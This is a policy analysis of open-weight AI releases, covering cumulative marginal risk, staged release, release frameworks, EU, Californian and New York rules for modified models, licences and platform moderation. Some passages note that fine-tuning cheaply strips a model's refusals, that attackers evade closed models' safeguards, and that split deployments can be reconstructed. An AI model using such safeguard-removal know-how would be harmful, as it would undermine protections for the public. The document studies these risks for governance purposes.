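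### Small steps add up

Suppose that each new release adds 5% to the risk present at the time, and that every developer measures this correctly and calls it immaterial. After five releases, the total is

1.05⁵ ≈ 1.28

times what it was, an increase of 28%. After fifteen it has more than doubled. The fifteenth release alone adds almost twice as much harm as the first did, yet its developer can still report an increase of 5%. For this reason, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating marginal risk in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

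The problem is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes this as a "boiling frog" scenario, in which many minor increases in risk lead to the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" for developers to compare an open-weight release only with earlier ones. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI accept the point too, and write that developers should also consider absolute risk, because a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any clear jump.

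Developers' policies are also inconsistent about which baseline they use. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), some developers compare a model with human performance, some with their own previous model and some with competitors' models, whereas most mature safety-critical industries use a stable baseline.

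The usual reply is that withholding a model protects nobody if an equally dangerous one is already online. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found versions of this reasoning in the safety policies of at least six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of those clauses apply the same logic to when a company may weaken its own safeguards, rather than to whether it should release weights.

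Williams and colleagues show that the reply that another model is already available holds only if people with bad intentions know about that model, can easily switch to it, and would gain nothing from using both. A famous model that runs on common software could reach people who would never have found an obscure one, and two models with different strengths may be more useful together than either is alone. Accidental harms, such as those from bad health advice, grow with the number of users even if every model is equally safe.

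The reply is still strong for a model that is no more dangerous than one already available. Releasing it doesn't raise the highest level of dangerous ability available, so even a hundred such releases need not add up to a larger risk. The reply is much weaker for a model that is slightly more dangerous, because the developer could have prevented that increase. Inkling was probably no more dangerous than a model already available. Kimi K3 was more dangerous, at least for hacking, since it beat the previous open-weight leader in the government tests. Whoever released the next model could then use Kimi K3 as the baseline.

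A fixed limit on absolute risk would solve this, but absolute risk is hard to measure because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence about their causes. Williams and colleagues give this as a reason companies prefer relative measures. A fixed capability threshold, such as OpenAI's "High" level, is a workable substitute. A developer can test whether a model gives a novice real help with a known biological threat without estimating how many people will attempt an attack, and the result doesn't change when a competitor releases a more dangerous model.

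### When is it better to wait?

A developer cannot withdraw weights once it has published them, so waiting keeps both choices open. To estimate how much this is worth, suppose there are two periods and a released model brings a benefit *b* in each. With probability *p*, the model is dangerous and releasing it also causes a loss *L*. A developer that waits one period learns whether the model is dangerous and releases it only if it is safe.

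value of releasing now = 2b − pL

value of waiting = (1 − p)b

Waiting gives up the whole first period's benefit, and the second period's too if the model proves dangerous, but it avoids the loss. It is the better choice when

(1 − p)b > 2b − pL, which means L > b(1 + p) / p

If *p* is 5%, waiting is better once the loss exceeds 21 times the benefit of one period. A developer that ignored the option to wait would release whenever 2b is greater than pL, which here means for any loss below 40b. For losses between 21b and 40b, releasing now does more good than harm on average, but waiting does better. At a loss of 30b, for example, releasing now is worth 0.5b and waiting is worth 0.95b.

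The calculation assumes that the two periods are equally long and valuable, that the model does no harm while the developer waits, and that the loss is the same whenever it comes. It also assumes that by waiting, the developer learns for certain whether the model is dangerous. A delay is worth little if the developer learns nothing from it. If the developer catches 80% of dangerous models while waiting and never rejects a safe one, waiting is better than immediate release once the loss exceeds 26b. If the developer catches only half, waiting is never the best choice. Immediate release is then better for losses below 40b, and never releasing is better above that.

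If another developer is about to publish an equivalent model, withholding this one prevents little harm, but releasing it early also brings little benefit, because people could use the other model. If the harm and benefit shrink by the same proportion, the threshold stays at 21b. Competition favours release only if rival models share this model's dangers but not its benefits. Inkling may be an example, because its clearest advantage over other open-weight models is audio, which has little to do with weapons or hacking.

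Waiting harms security teams, among others, because they can't use the model to find and fix flaws. The benefit *b* includes the attacks they would have prevented that way. If attackers already have something as good, because they have evaded a closed model's safeguards or built their own, then *b* is larger, and it takes a larger loss to justify a delay. Thinking Machines Lab notes that because models improve so quickly, delays must be short enough for defenders' lessons to remain relevant.

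Waiting gives up less benefit if the developer offers the model through a hosted service in the meantime. If the service provides 80% of the benefit during the first period, and the provider can stop any serious misuse, waiting is better once the loss exceeds 5b, compared with 21b without the service. The 80% figure is illustrative, and it would be too high for a hospital or security team that can't send its data to an outside company.

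### Staged release

A developer can release a model in stages, first to a few chosen testers, then to the public through a monitored service, then through hosted fine-tuning, and finally by publishing the weights. It decides after each stage whether to continue. The developer still holds the weights during hosted fine-tuning, so it can watch for misuse and end access.

Thinking Machines Lab recommends this approach and says each step should depend on evidence. It has promised a more detailed policy but has not yet defined what evidence would be enough or what should stop the process. The last column of the table lists suggested tests, based on what the next stage would let people do.

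| Stage | What the developer can learn | What should permit the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Limited access for testers and defenders | The model's most dangerous abilities, and which flaws in other software need fixing first | Abilities stay below a limit set in advance, and defenders have had time to fix urgent flaws |
| Monitored public service | How people try to misuse the model and how often safeguards stop them | Misuse is rare, and the provider can detect and stop it |
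| Hosted fine-tuning | What the model can learn from others' data and what happens to its safeguards | Versions retrained for harm also stay below the limit, with no safeguards or monitoring |
| Published weights | Only what outsiders choose to report | There is no later stage, and no way back |

Moving from hosted fine-tuning to publishing the weights needs the strictest test, because the developer can no longer keep records of use, apply its filters or block users. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards for General-Purpose AI Systems* (2024) would allow it only if the developer is confident that the model poses minimal systemic risk. This standard is absolute, and much stricter than requiring that the release add no material risk beyond that of models others have already released.

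The early stages of a release can help defenders as well as the developer. Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could fix flaws before a similar model became public. Defenders benefit further if they can fine-tune the model. Thinking Machines Lab points out that the winners of the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest, had fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. The company also proposes giving vetted safety researchers access to a model's internals before release.

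But a trial period without serious misuse is weak evidence that a model is safe to publish. Suppose 1,000 customers use hosted fine-tuning and none of them does anything seriously wrong. By a standard statistical rule, the true share of dangerous users could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, and at that rate a million downloaders would include 3,000 dangerous ones. The real figure could be higher, because anyone planning harm has good reason to wait for the weights instead of using a service that keeps records. The developer therefore also has to attack the model itself, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

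Learning how people misuse a model can also conflict with preventing that misuse. Casper and colleagues note that a developer using hosted fine-tuning as a trial would typically not want to restrict the training data, because it wants to see how people would misuse the open weights. A provider that sells hosted fine-tuning permanently wants to prevent misuse. Thinking Machines Lab does both, and it earns its revenue from hosted fine-tuning, so it has a commercial reason to prefer a long third stage.

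Some intermediate forms of release use technical methods to keep users from seeing all the weights. In a split deployment, part of the model runs on the user's computer and the developer keeps the rest. This is slow because the two parts have to exchange data for every word fragment, and Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part if it is small. Encryption could in principle let people run a model without being able to read its weights, but current methods handle only models with tens of millions of weights, thousands of times smaller than the leading ones.

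Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work there, vetted security partners tested the model first, then more people got access through a hosted service, and Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro looked similar to outsiders, but on the day the company opened its hosted service, it promised to publish the weights by a fixed date. A fixed delay gives defenders some warning, but the release is fully staged only if the developer would have withheld the weights after finding a serious problem.

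### A Chinese framework and an American one

The framework that Tse and colleagues published for Concordia AI and Z.ai in November 2026 is a rare attempt to set release rules specifically for open weights. It asks developers to judge four things together:

- Deployment environment: where and under what rules people will run the model, and who can supervise it.
- Threat source: who or what could cause harm, from ordinary users with published tricks to organizations with a developer's resources.
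- Enabling capability: what the model makes possible without safeguards, after the best-equipped attacker has fine-tuned it.
- Societal resilience: how well society can withstand and recover from the harm.

A release crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what the fourth can absorb. For example, a model that is good at finding flaws in hospital software has the same ability whether it is open or closed, but open weights let criminals use it unsupervised. The release may still be acceptable if hospitals fix flaws within days, but it may not be if they take months.

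The triggers are stricter for open weights because the first two dimensions get worse when anyone can run and change a model. A capability that is tolerable in a monitored service can therefore be too dangerous in a model with published weights.

Developers then sort models into three zones. A model is in the green zone if the risk is broadly acceptable even for maliciously retrained versions, and developers publish its weights. They use a restricted or staged release for models in the yellow zone and suspend the release of those in the red zone. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, only the rest of society can respond.

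Tse and colleagues don't say how much stricter the triggers should be, which is the framework's main weakness. Two developers could apply it honestly to the same model and put the model in different zones. Resilience, such as the capacity of hospitals, also varies between countries, but the weights can be downloaded in all of them, so a developer has to decide which countries' resilience to consider.

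Tse and colleagues also use a moving baseline, recommending the most intensive testing for models that exceed the best closed ones and lighter measures for models well below them. But a model doesn't become safer when closed models improve. An open-weight model that reached Mythos Preview's hacking ability after closed models had moved far ahead would qualify for lighter testing. The framework's fixed red lines and its call for regular reviews of cumulative risk should limit this problem, provided the lighter tests can show when a model has crossed a line.

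Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* takes a different approach.

| Question | Concordia AI and Z.ai | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Are the limits lower for open weights? | Yes | No, but Meta judges risk and safeguards for the planned form of release |
| What is the baseline? | Fixed red lines, plus existing tools and closed models | Mainly a world without general-purpose AI |
| Which risks are covered? | Misuse and accidents | Catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, hacking and loss of control |
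| What happens above the limit? | Restricted or staged release, or none | No deployment unless safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate" or lower |

Meta applies the same standards to open, hosted and closed releases. In practice, this can restrict open releases as much as setting a lower risk threshold for them would. Meta rates a model "high" risk if deploying it could substantially contribute to a catastrophic scenario, and then requires safeguards that work in the planned form of release. Since people can remove most safeguards from published weights, a strict reading of this requirement would rule out open release for nearly every high-risk model.

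Meta's baseline also makes it harder for risk to build up through a series of small increases. Meta considers catastrophes that people could not cause with existing tools and no general-purpose AI, so earlier AI releases don't raise the baseline. Its 2025 policy was weaker because, as Williams and colleagues report, a model reached the critical level only if the scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Two equally dangerous models could both have stayed below that level, because either could have enabled the scenario without the other. The newer version keeps a similar phrase in part of its definition of critical risk, but the "high" level no longer depends on it.

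Both documents leave the decision to the developer. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk approves a release, and the company promises to update its published risk report when a model moves from closed to open. In August, Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI* (2026) reported that Meta planned to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its more powerful model, within weeks. For that release, an updated risk report would let outsiders see whether Meta had tested for retraining by others, but whether the risk was acceptable would be harder for them to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every developer it reviewed below 25% on defining tolerable risk in terms that outsiders can verify.

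## Who is responsible for a modified model?

Several parties share responsibility for a modified model, and the one that modified it often has the fewest duties. Under the EU's AI Act, the original developer has nearly all the duties for the model itself, while a firm that fine-tunes it usually has none. That firm may still be liable under the EU's new product liability rules if its changes hurt someone. California and New York regulate only developers that use very large amounts of computing power, so their laws exclude almost everyone who modifies an open-weight model.

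### One model, four organizations

Suppose a software firm fine-tunes Inkling on doctor-patient conversations and uploads the modified model to Hugging Face. A health company then uses it to build an app, and the app gives a patient dangerous advice.

| Party | What it knows | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, the original developer | How it trained and tested the base model | Test before release, document the model, publish a corrected version |
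| The software firm | Its own data and changes | Compare the model before and after training, repair it, or not publish it |
| Hugging Face, the hosting platform | What uploaders declare, and how often people download the files | Demand information, add warnings, restrict or remove the files |
| The health company | What patients ask and what the app answers | Filter and monitor answers, or switch the app off |

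The health company can stop the harm fastest but knows least about its cause. The software firm is best placed to notice that retraining weakened the safeguards, because it has both versions of the model. In Inkling's model card, Thinking Machines Lab leaves much of the work to downstream developers. It advises them to test the model for their own use and to add filters and monitoring. It also tells them to avoid medical uses without further training, specialist validation and human oversight. Tse and colleagues argue that firms that adapt, host or deploy a model each need their own internal controls, but they leave open who is responsible when someone modifies a model for harm.

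### What the EU asks of the developer

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. They cover providers, who develop a model and put it on the EU market under their own name, even if they are based outside the EU and charge nothing. Open-source models are exempt from some of the duties, as set out in the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
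|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for firms that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, for foreign providers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment, adversarial testing, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

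To qualify for the exemption, a provider must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model freely. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) rule out licences that forbid commercial use or require extra permission above a certain number of users. This would exclude Llama 4, whose licence has such a user limit. It should also exclude Mistral's Devstral 2, since Vercel's *Open weight models for teams routing production traffic off frontier APIs* reports that companies with monthly revenue above $20 million need a commercial licence. Providers may sell optional services, so selling Tinker would not by itself disqualify Thinking Machines Lab.

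Weights don't show a downstream firm how the developer tested the model or where its safeguards fail. The exempt provider has no duty to explain this to the firm, because the exemption rests on the idea that a provider who publishes this much is already transparent.

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, meaning those whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in this category. Publishing the weights of such a model makes it transparent but does not make it safe, so its provider must still assess and reduce the risk.

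Inkling is just over the line. Hugging Face gives its training data as 45 trillion tokens, and the model uses 41 billion weights for each token. The usual estimate is six operations per weight per token:

6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵

The European Commission offers this formula for dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Inkling uses only some of its weights for each token, so the estimate should use its 41 billion active weights rather than the full 975 billion, which would give 2.6 × 10²⁶. Raschka reports more than 30 million attempts during reinforcement learning. If each ran to 10,000 tokens, generating them and training on them would have added about 1%. Since the Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, Thinking Machines Lab could still calculate a total below 10²⁵ from its own records.

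A provider above the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced. Thinking Machines Lab would have a reasonable case, because Inkling trailed both closed and open rivals on release. The lab could not rely on its safeguards, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage systemic risk, not as proof that the risk is absent.

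The 2026 amendments to the AI Act, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, mostly concern rules other than those for general-purpose models. They postponed duties for many high-risk AI systems, which could include medical ones, to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The political deal reached in May left the core duties for general-purpose models unchanged, according to Your AI Reference. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of these models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

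Under the amendments, the EU's AI Office alone oversees an AI system when the same company, or group of companies, made both the system and its underlying model, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains. In the medical example, different companies made the model and the app, so that rule doesn't apply. The AI Office would supervise Thinking Machines Lab's duties for Inkling, while a national authority would usually supervise the app.

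Enforcement has a practical limit too. The Commission can ask a provider to withdraw a model from the market, but the provider of an open-weight model can remove only its own copy. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice takes account of this. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), it encourages developers of open-weight models to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users.

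### The one-third rule

The AI Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. The European Commission says this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a practical indicator, it asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For Inkling, the line is

1.1 × 10²⁵ / 3 ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴

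Ordinary fine-tuning comes nowhere near it:

| New training data for Inkling | Operations | Comparison with the line |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 million times below |
| 1 billion tokens | 2.5 × 10²⁰ | 15,000 times below |
| 1 trillion tokens | 2.5 × 10²³ | 15 times below |
| 15 trillion tokens | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | At the line |

In one of its worked examples, the Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100 processor runs at half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At that speed, a billion tokens would take about 140 processor-hours, and reaching the threshold would take about two million. At $2.50 an hour, the billion tokens would cost roughly $350 and reaching the threshold roughly $5 million.

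A firm that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and training data. But if the original model carried systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the firm must meet all the duties on risk assessment and security. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the threshold and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

Oddly, whether a modifier counts as a provider under this rule can depend on whether the original developer published how much computing the training took. If the modifier cannot know or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. For example, a model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ operations is below the systemic-risk threshold. If the developer had published that figure, a modifier could use up to 2 × 10²⁴ operations without becoming a provider. If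 the modifier had no way to know or estimate it, the limit would be 3.3 × 10²², one-sixtieth as much.

The threshold also seems to apply to each firm's modifications separately. If four firms in a row each used 30% of the original compute, together they would have used more compute than it took to train the base model, but no firm would have crossed the threshold.

Hosted fine-tuning can also make it unclear who modified the model. The Commission says control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding this. A customer who trains Inkling on Tinker chooses the data and the method, but Thinking Machines Lab runs the machines. If the Commission decided that the lab had made the change, the derivative would be part of the lab's model, and the lab's duties would extend to it.

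### Does computing power track risk?

The computing power used to modify a model is a reasonable indicator of new general abilities but a poor one of lost safeguards. Removing most of a model's refusals can cost well under a dollar, and even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken them.

Compute isn't a precise measure of ability either. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about half as much compute to train as Inkling, which puts Kimi K2.5 below the systemic-risk threshold. Yet the two models score about the same on several tests in Inkling's model card. On fixing software bugs, for example, Inkling scores 77.6% and Kimi K2.5 scores 76.8%.

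The main argument for the rule is that it spares people who pose little danger. Most models on Hugging Face have very few users, so a duty to assess every derivative would mostly burden hobbyists and small firms. Someone who strips out safeguards to commit crimes would ignore such a duty. Many hobbyists would fall outside the Act anyway, because it covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity.

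The Commission's reasoning also implies that someone other than the modifier should deal with small changes. It makes modifiers responsible for large changes because the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how those changes will affect systemic risk. The provider can easily foresee that others will remove safeguards at low cost, so this presumably belongs in its risk assessment. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, tested versions of Inkling that it had trained to comply with harmful requests. This division of labour works for catastrophic misuse but badly for the medical app, because no base developer can test every hospital's or software firm's derivative.

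The one-third figure is only an indicator, and the guidelines are not binding. The Commission could treat a change that used little computing as significant if it greatly increased systemic risk, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means. A better rule for safety might require any firm that sells a derivative to repeat a short set of tests and publish the results, however little computing the modification used. The tests would have to be cheap and standardized, and standardizing them is difficult while small changes in the set-up can shift safety scores.

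### When a modified model hurts someone

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim compensation for injury, including medically recognized psychological harm, and for damage to private property or data. They have to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The directive expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It does not cover discrimination or a company's lost profits, so if a fine-tuned model rejected a woman's loan application because of her sex, she would need to rely on other laws.

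In the medical example, the injured patient's clearest claim is against the health company, as the app's manufacturer. Getting the model for free is not a defense. The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the resulting defects.

It is unclear whether Thinking Machines Lab could use the exemption. The company charges nothing for Inkling, but the release attracts customers to Tinker, so a court might see the release as part of a commercial activity. The directive's introduction also describes open-source software as having openly shared source code, and weights released without the training code may not fit that description. The new rules did not yet apply at the time of the July release, but they would cover an app launched in January 2027.

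The software firm can become a manufacturer by making a substantial modification outside the original manufacturer's control and then putting the result on the market. Where product safety law has no test of its own, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
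- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

This test does not depend on computing power, and the Commission says its AI Act guidelines do not apply to liability law. A firm whose modification used 15,000 times less computing power than the one-third threshold could therefore have no obligations as a model provider under the AI Act and still have to compensate an injured patient.

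The first condition could also leave more liability with developers who promote customization. Thinking Machines Lab recommends Inkling as a base for fine-tuning, so it would struggle to argue that it did not foresee ordinary fine-tuning. Its position would be stronger if a firm used the model in medicine without extra validation, because the lab warned against doing so.

A modifier has a defence if the defect lies in a part of the product that its modification did not affect. This makes sense for a car with new brakes, but a neural network is not clearly divided into parts. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, and a small adapter can influence every answer. The modifier would probably have to show that the unmodified model made the same mistake.

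The directive also gives firms a reason to keep records. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume that its product was defective if it does not. When several firms are liable for the same harm, the patient can claim the full amount from any one of them, which then has to recover the others' shares. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes building on this approach by making commercial distributors of open-weight models bear proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harm. The difficulty is deciding which harms are foreseeable when a model has so many possible uses.

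### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish information about their risks and report serious incidents. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes operations used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes that a developer makes to an earlier model, so a company can't avoid the law by dividing its training into stages.

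SB 53 mostly does not cover changes made by anyone other than the original developer. On the most natural reading, a company counts as a frontier developer only if it used the threshold amount of computing itself. The law therefore would not cover a firm that uses 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations to modify somebody else's frontier model, even if the firm removes every safeguard. A frontier developer has to publish a new report when it releases a substantially modified version of its own model, but nobody has to publish one for a version modified by someone else.

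Inkling was trained with about a ninth of the compute needed for California's SB 53 to cover it. GPT-5 was also below the threshold, if Epoch's speculative estimate is right. The law therefore probably covers few open-weight models at present, although the threshold will matter more as training runs grow.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Unlike California's law, the version the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the new model's computing cost more than $5 million. But it regulated only developers that had spent over $100 million on training frontier models, so a small firm that distilled or fine-tuned one would still have been exempt. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Neither approach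 covers the software firm in the medical example.

### What a licence can enforce

Developers can try to control later use through licences. Permissive licences, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, allow almost anything as long as people keep certain notices. Restrictive ones forbid particular uses, such as surveillance, or set conditions for large companies. Terms can vary within one model family. Vercel notes that Google released the first three generations of Gemma under its own licence, which listed prohibited uses, and Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 in April 2026.

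Inkling is released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) adds restrictions and is written to bind anyone who downloads or uses the weights, including modified versions. A user questioned how the two fit together in a thread on Inkling's Hugging Face page, *Apache-2.0 license clarification*. Someone else offers a copy, *Inkling - Independent Apache 2.0 Mirror*, under the Apache licence alone. The operator, who says the policy isn't part of that licence, doesn't ask anyone to accept it.

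The mirror's operator has a good legal argument. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, argue that Apache 2.0 grants such broad rights that it leaves no room for extra limits on use. They identify further obstacles to enforcing a separate policy:

- American courts have generally been reluctant to enforce terms that a website merely links to, unless the user had proper notice of them.
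- Copyright protects human authorship, and weights are the product of an automated process. If weights have no copyright protection, a licence based on copyright may have little to enforce.
- The developer usually can't see how people use the model, so it rarely learns of a breach.

A developer would have a stronger contract with people who had to click to accept its terms before downloading the model, but anyone who got the files from a mirror would not have agreed to those terms.

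Restrictions also disappear from view as people build on each other's models. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, examined 2.14 million models on Hugging Face. They found 1,916 original models with ethical restrictions and traced 133,812 descendants. The share of descendants that still showed such restrictions roughly followed

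share = 2^(−steps / 1.31)

which gives 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. By the seventh step, public records were good enough to determine the position of only 9% of models. Software packages keep this information better because they list the packages they depend on in a form that programs can read. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights without carrying its licence along, so each uploader has to state the terms again.

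Licence terms are lost even more often when models are built into applications. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) found that 0.4% of software projects kept the special AI licence of the model they used, and *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) put the figure at 4.2%. Not all the other projects violated the model's terms, because a project can put its own code under a different licence and still respect them. But some changes are hard to defend. Laufer and colleagues found models under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use, that were derived from models whose licences forbade it.

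A restriction may still be legally binding after it has disappeared from a model's page. The health company could then break terms it had no practical way of discovering. Restrictive licences work best against large, identifiable companies that check their contracts, and these companies are rarely the most likely to misuse a model.

Chae and colleagues propose a version of Apache 2.0 for models that includes the use policy in the licence. This would remove the contradiction in Inkling's terms. The licence would no longer be open source by the Open Source Initiative's standards, which forbid limits on the field of use. It might still qualify for the AI Act's exemption, since the Commission accepts proportionate, safety-related restrictions.

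### From model cards to safety cards

A model card is the description that accompanies a model, usually covering its purpose, training and test results. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a card and 75.2% had some safety-specific information, but only 21.2% referred to an acceptable use policy. More popular models did not have noticeably better safety documentation. However, the researchers measured the depth of this documentation by counting keywords, and a card can mention biological weapons without giving any test results.

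They propose a safety card that concentrates on where a model came from and how it behaves under pressure. It would record:

- the model's ancestors, including any model whose outputs its developer used as training data
- who or what shaped its refusals and other safety behaviour
- how it failed in realistic tests of misuse, and under what conditions.

Axios reported that Inkling's final training phase used data generated by other open models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Inkling's model card mentions synthetic data but doesn't name Kimi. Willison found the card much shorter than he had come to expect from American laboratories, and he wrote that the separate document on training data had "almost nothing of interest in it". The software firm in the medical example could read both documents and not realize that some of Inkling's behavior might come from Kimi.

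If model cards listed each model's ancestors, firms could check whether their own model descended from one in which researchers had found a fault, such as a hidden trigger. A derivative's card would be more useful still if it gave refusal rates before and after the additional training, because the next firm to build on the model often has no other evidence of what changed.

Developers would write these safety cards themselves, so they could leave out bad results. Chae and colleagues suggest outside audits, checks by platforms and cryptographic signatures that show who wrote a card. Signatures can prove that nobody altered the card, but not that its contents are true. The cards would mainly help honest firms avoid accidents.

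### What hosting platforms can do

When a developer uploads a model to a site run by another company, such as Hugging Face, the Commission treats the developer as the provider, so the host doesn't take on the AI Act's duties for the model. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, however, the host must let people report illegal content, and it can lose its protection from liability if it knows about such content and fails to act quickly. The law does not require it to monitor everything its users upload.

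Deciding which models to remove is hard because an AI model can both contain content and serve as an open-ended tool, as Gorwa and Veale (2023) point out in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*. A moderator can recognize an illegal image by looking at it, but can learn little from a file of weights until someone runs it, and the same model might be used to write a thriller or a fraudulent email. The clearest cases for removal are models that their makers built or advertised for an illegal purpose, such as producing sexual images of children.

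Removing a model from a hosting site leaves existing copies in circulation, but it makes the model harder to find, which matters when most users would not search far for it. Companies that run open-weight models for customers have more control than sites that only store files. If the health company used such a service, both it and the service provider could watch for dangerous advice.

Platforms could also improve the records that others in the chain rely on. Xu and colleagues simulated three rules for filling in missing licence information. Two rules copied restrictions from a model's ancestors, but they did not change how many steps auditors could trace until the platform had applied them to well over half of the models with missing information. Many models had no ancestor with a clear licence to copy. The third rule required every model to have a declared licence, with a restrictive one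 as the default. At 75% enforcement, it extended the traceable chain from 7 steps to about 20 on average, though results varied widely between simulations.

That improvement is partly built into the method, because the simulation counts any declaration as an answer, even a wrong one. A platform would also have to check declarations, at least for widely used models. Tse and colleagues describe techniques that can infer a derivative's base model, which could expose false or missing declarations. People can defeat these techniques with some effort, but most uploaders who leave out a model's parent are probably careless and have no reason to try.

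## Can governments restrict open weights, and should they?

A government can stop a developer in its own country from publishing a model's weights. Once the weights are public, the government can make them harder to find or run but cannot get them back. As of late November 2026, the United States had no general restriction on publishing or using open-weight models, and China was still letting its companies publish very strong ones. Most measures under discussion in Washington would change which models American companies use but would do much less to stop criminals.

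### American policy before 2026

In October 2023, President Biden asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the Commerce Department, to study the risks and benefits of open weights. The agency reported in July 2024 that it had too little evidence either to support restrictions or to rule them out in the future. It advised the government to monitor open models, compare the evidence with agreed warning signs, and restrict access only if the evidence justified it.

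In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued an export rule that would have required licences for the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule exempted published weights because nobody can contain them in practice, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* explains. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open-weight one, since people abroad could already download something better. The government withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026).

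In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump let developers choose between open and closed release but told agencies to support open models, partly so that American ones would become the standard abroad. He also had the Commerce Department test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. Its arrival revived several ideas that the administration had considered and dropped in 2025. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* describes the first four ideas in the table. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the fifth in July.

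| Option | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist | Require a licence for American exports to a listed Chinese developer |
| Security advisory | Warn companies about Chinese developers without binding anyone |
| Liability for hosts | Let companies host Chinese models only if they guarantee security and accept liability for breaches |
| Supply-chain rules | Restrict Chinese models under the department's powers to protect technology supply chains |
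| Sanctions | Forbid Americans to do business with a Chinese developer |

The administration then narrowed its complaint. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reports that Trump's technology adviser Michael Kratsios defended open models and ordinary distillation, but that the administration accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model by distilling it. Bessent threatened sanctions and blacklisting for covert distillation on an industrial scale. The complaint was now about how a company trained its model, regardless of whether it published the weights. In April, House Republican Bill Huizenga had proposed a similar approach in draft legislation that would have had the government identify Chinese and Russian entities that copy American models and consider sanctions against them, according to Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026).

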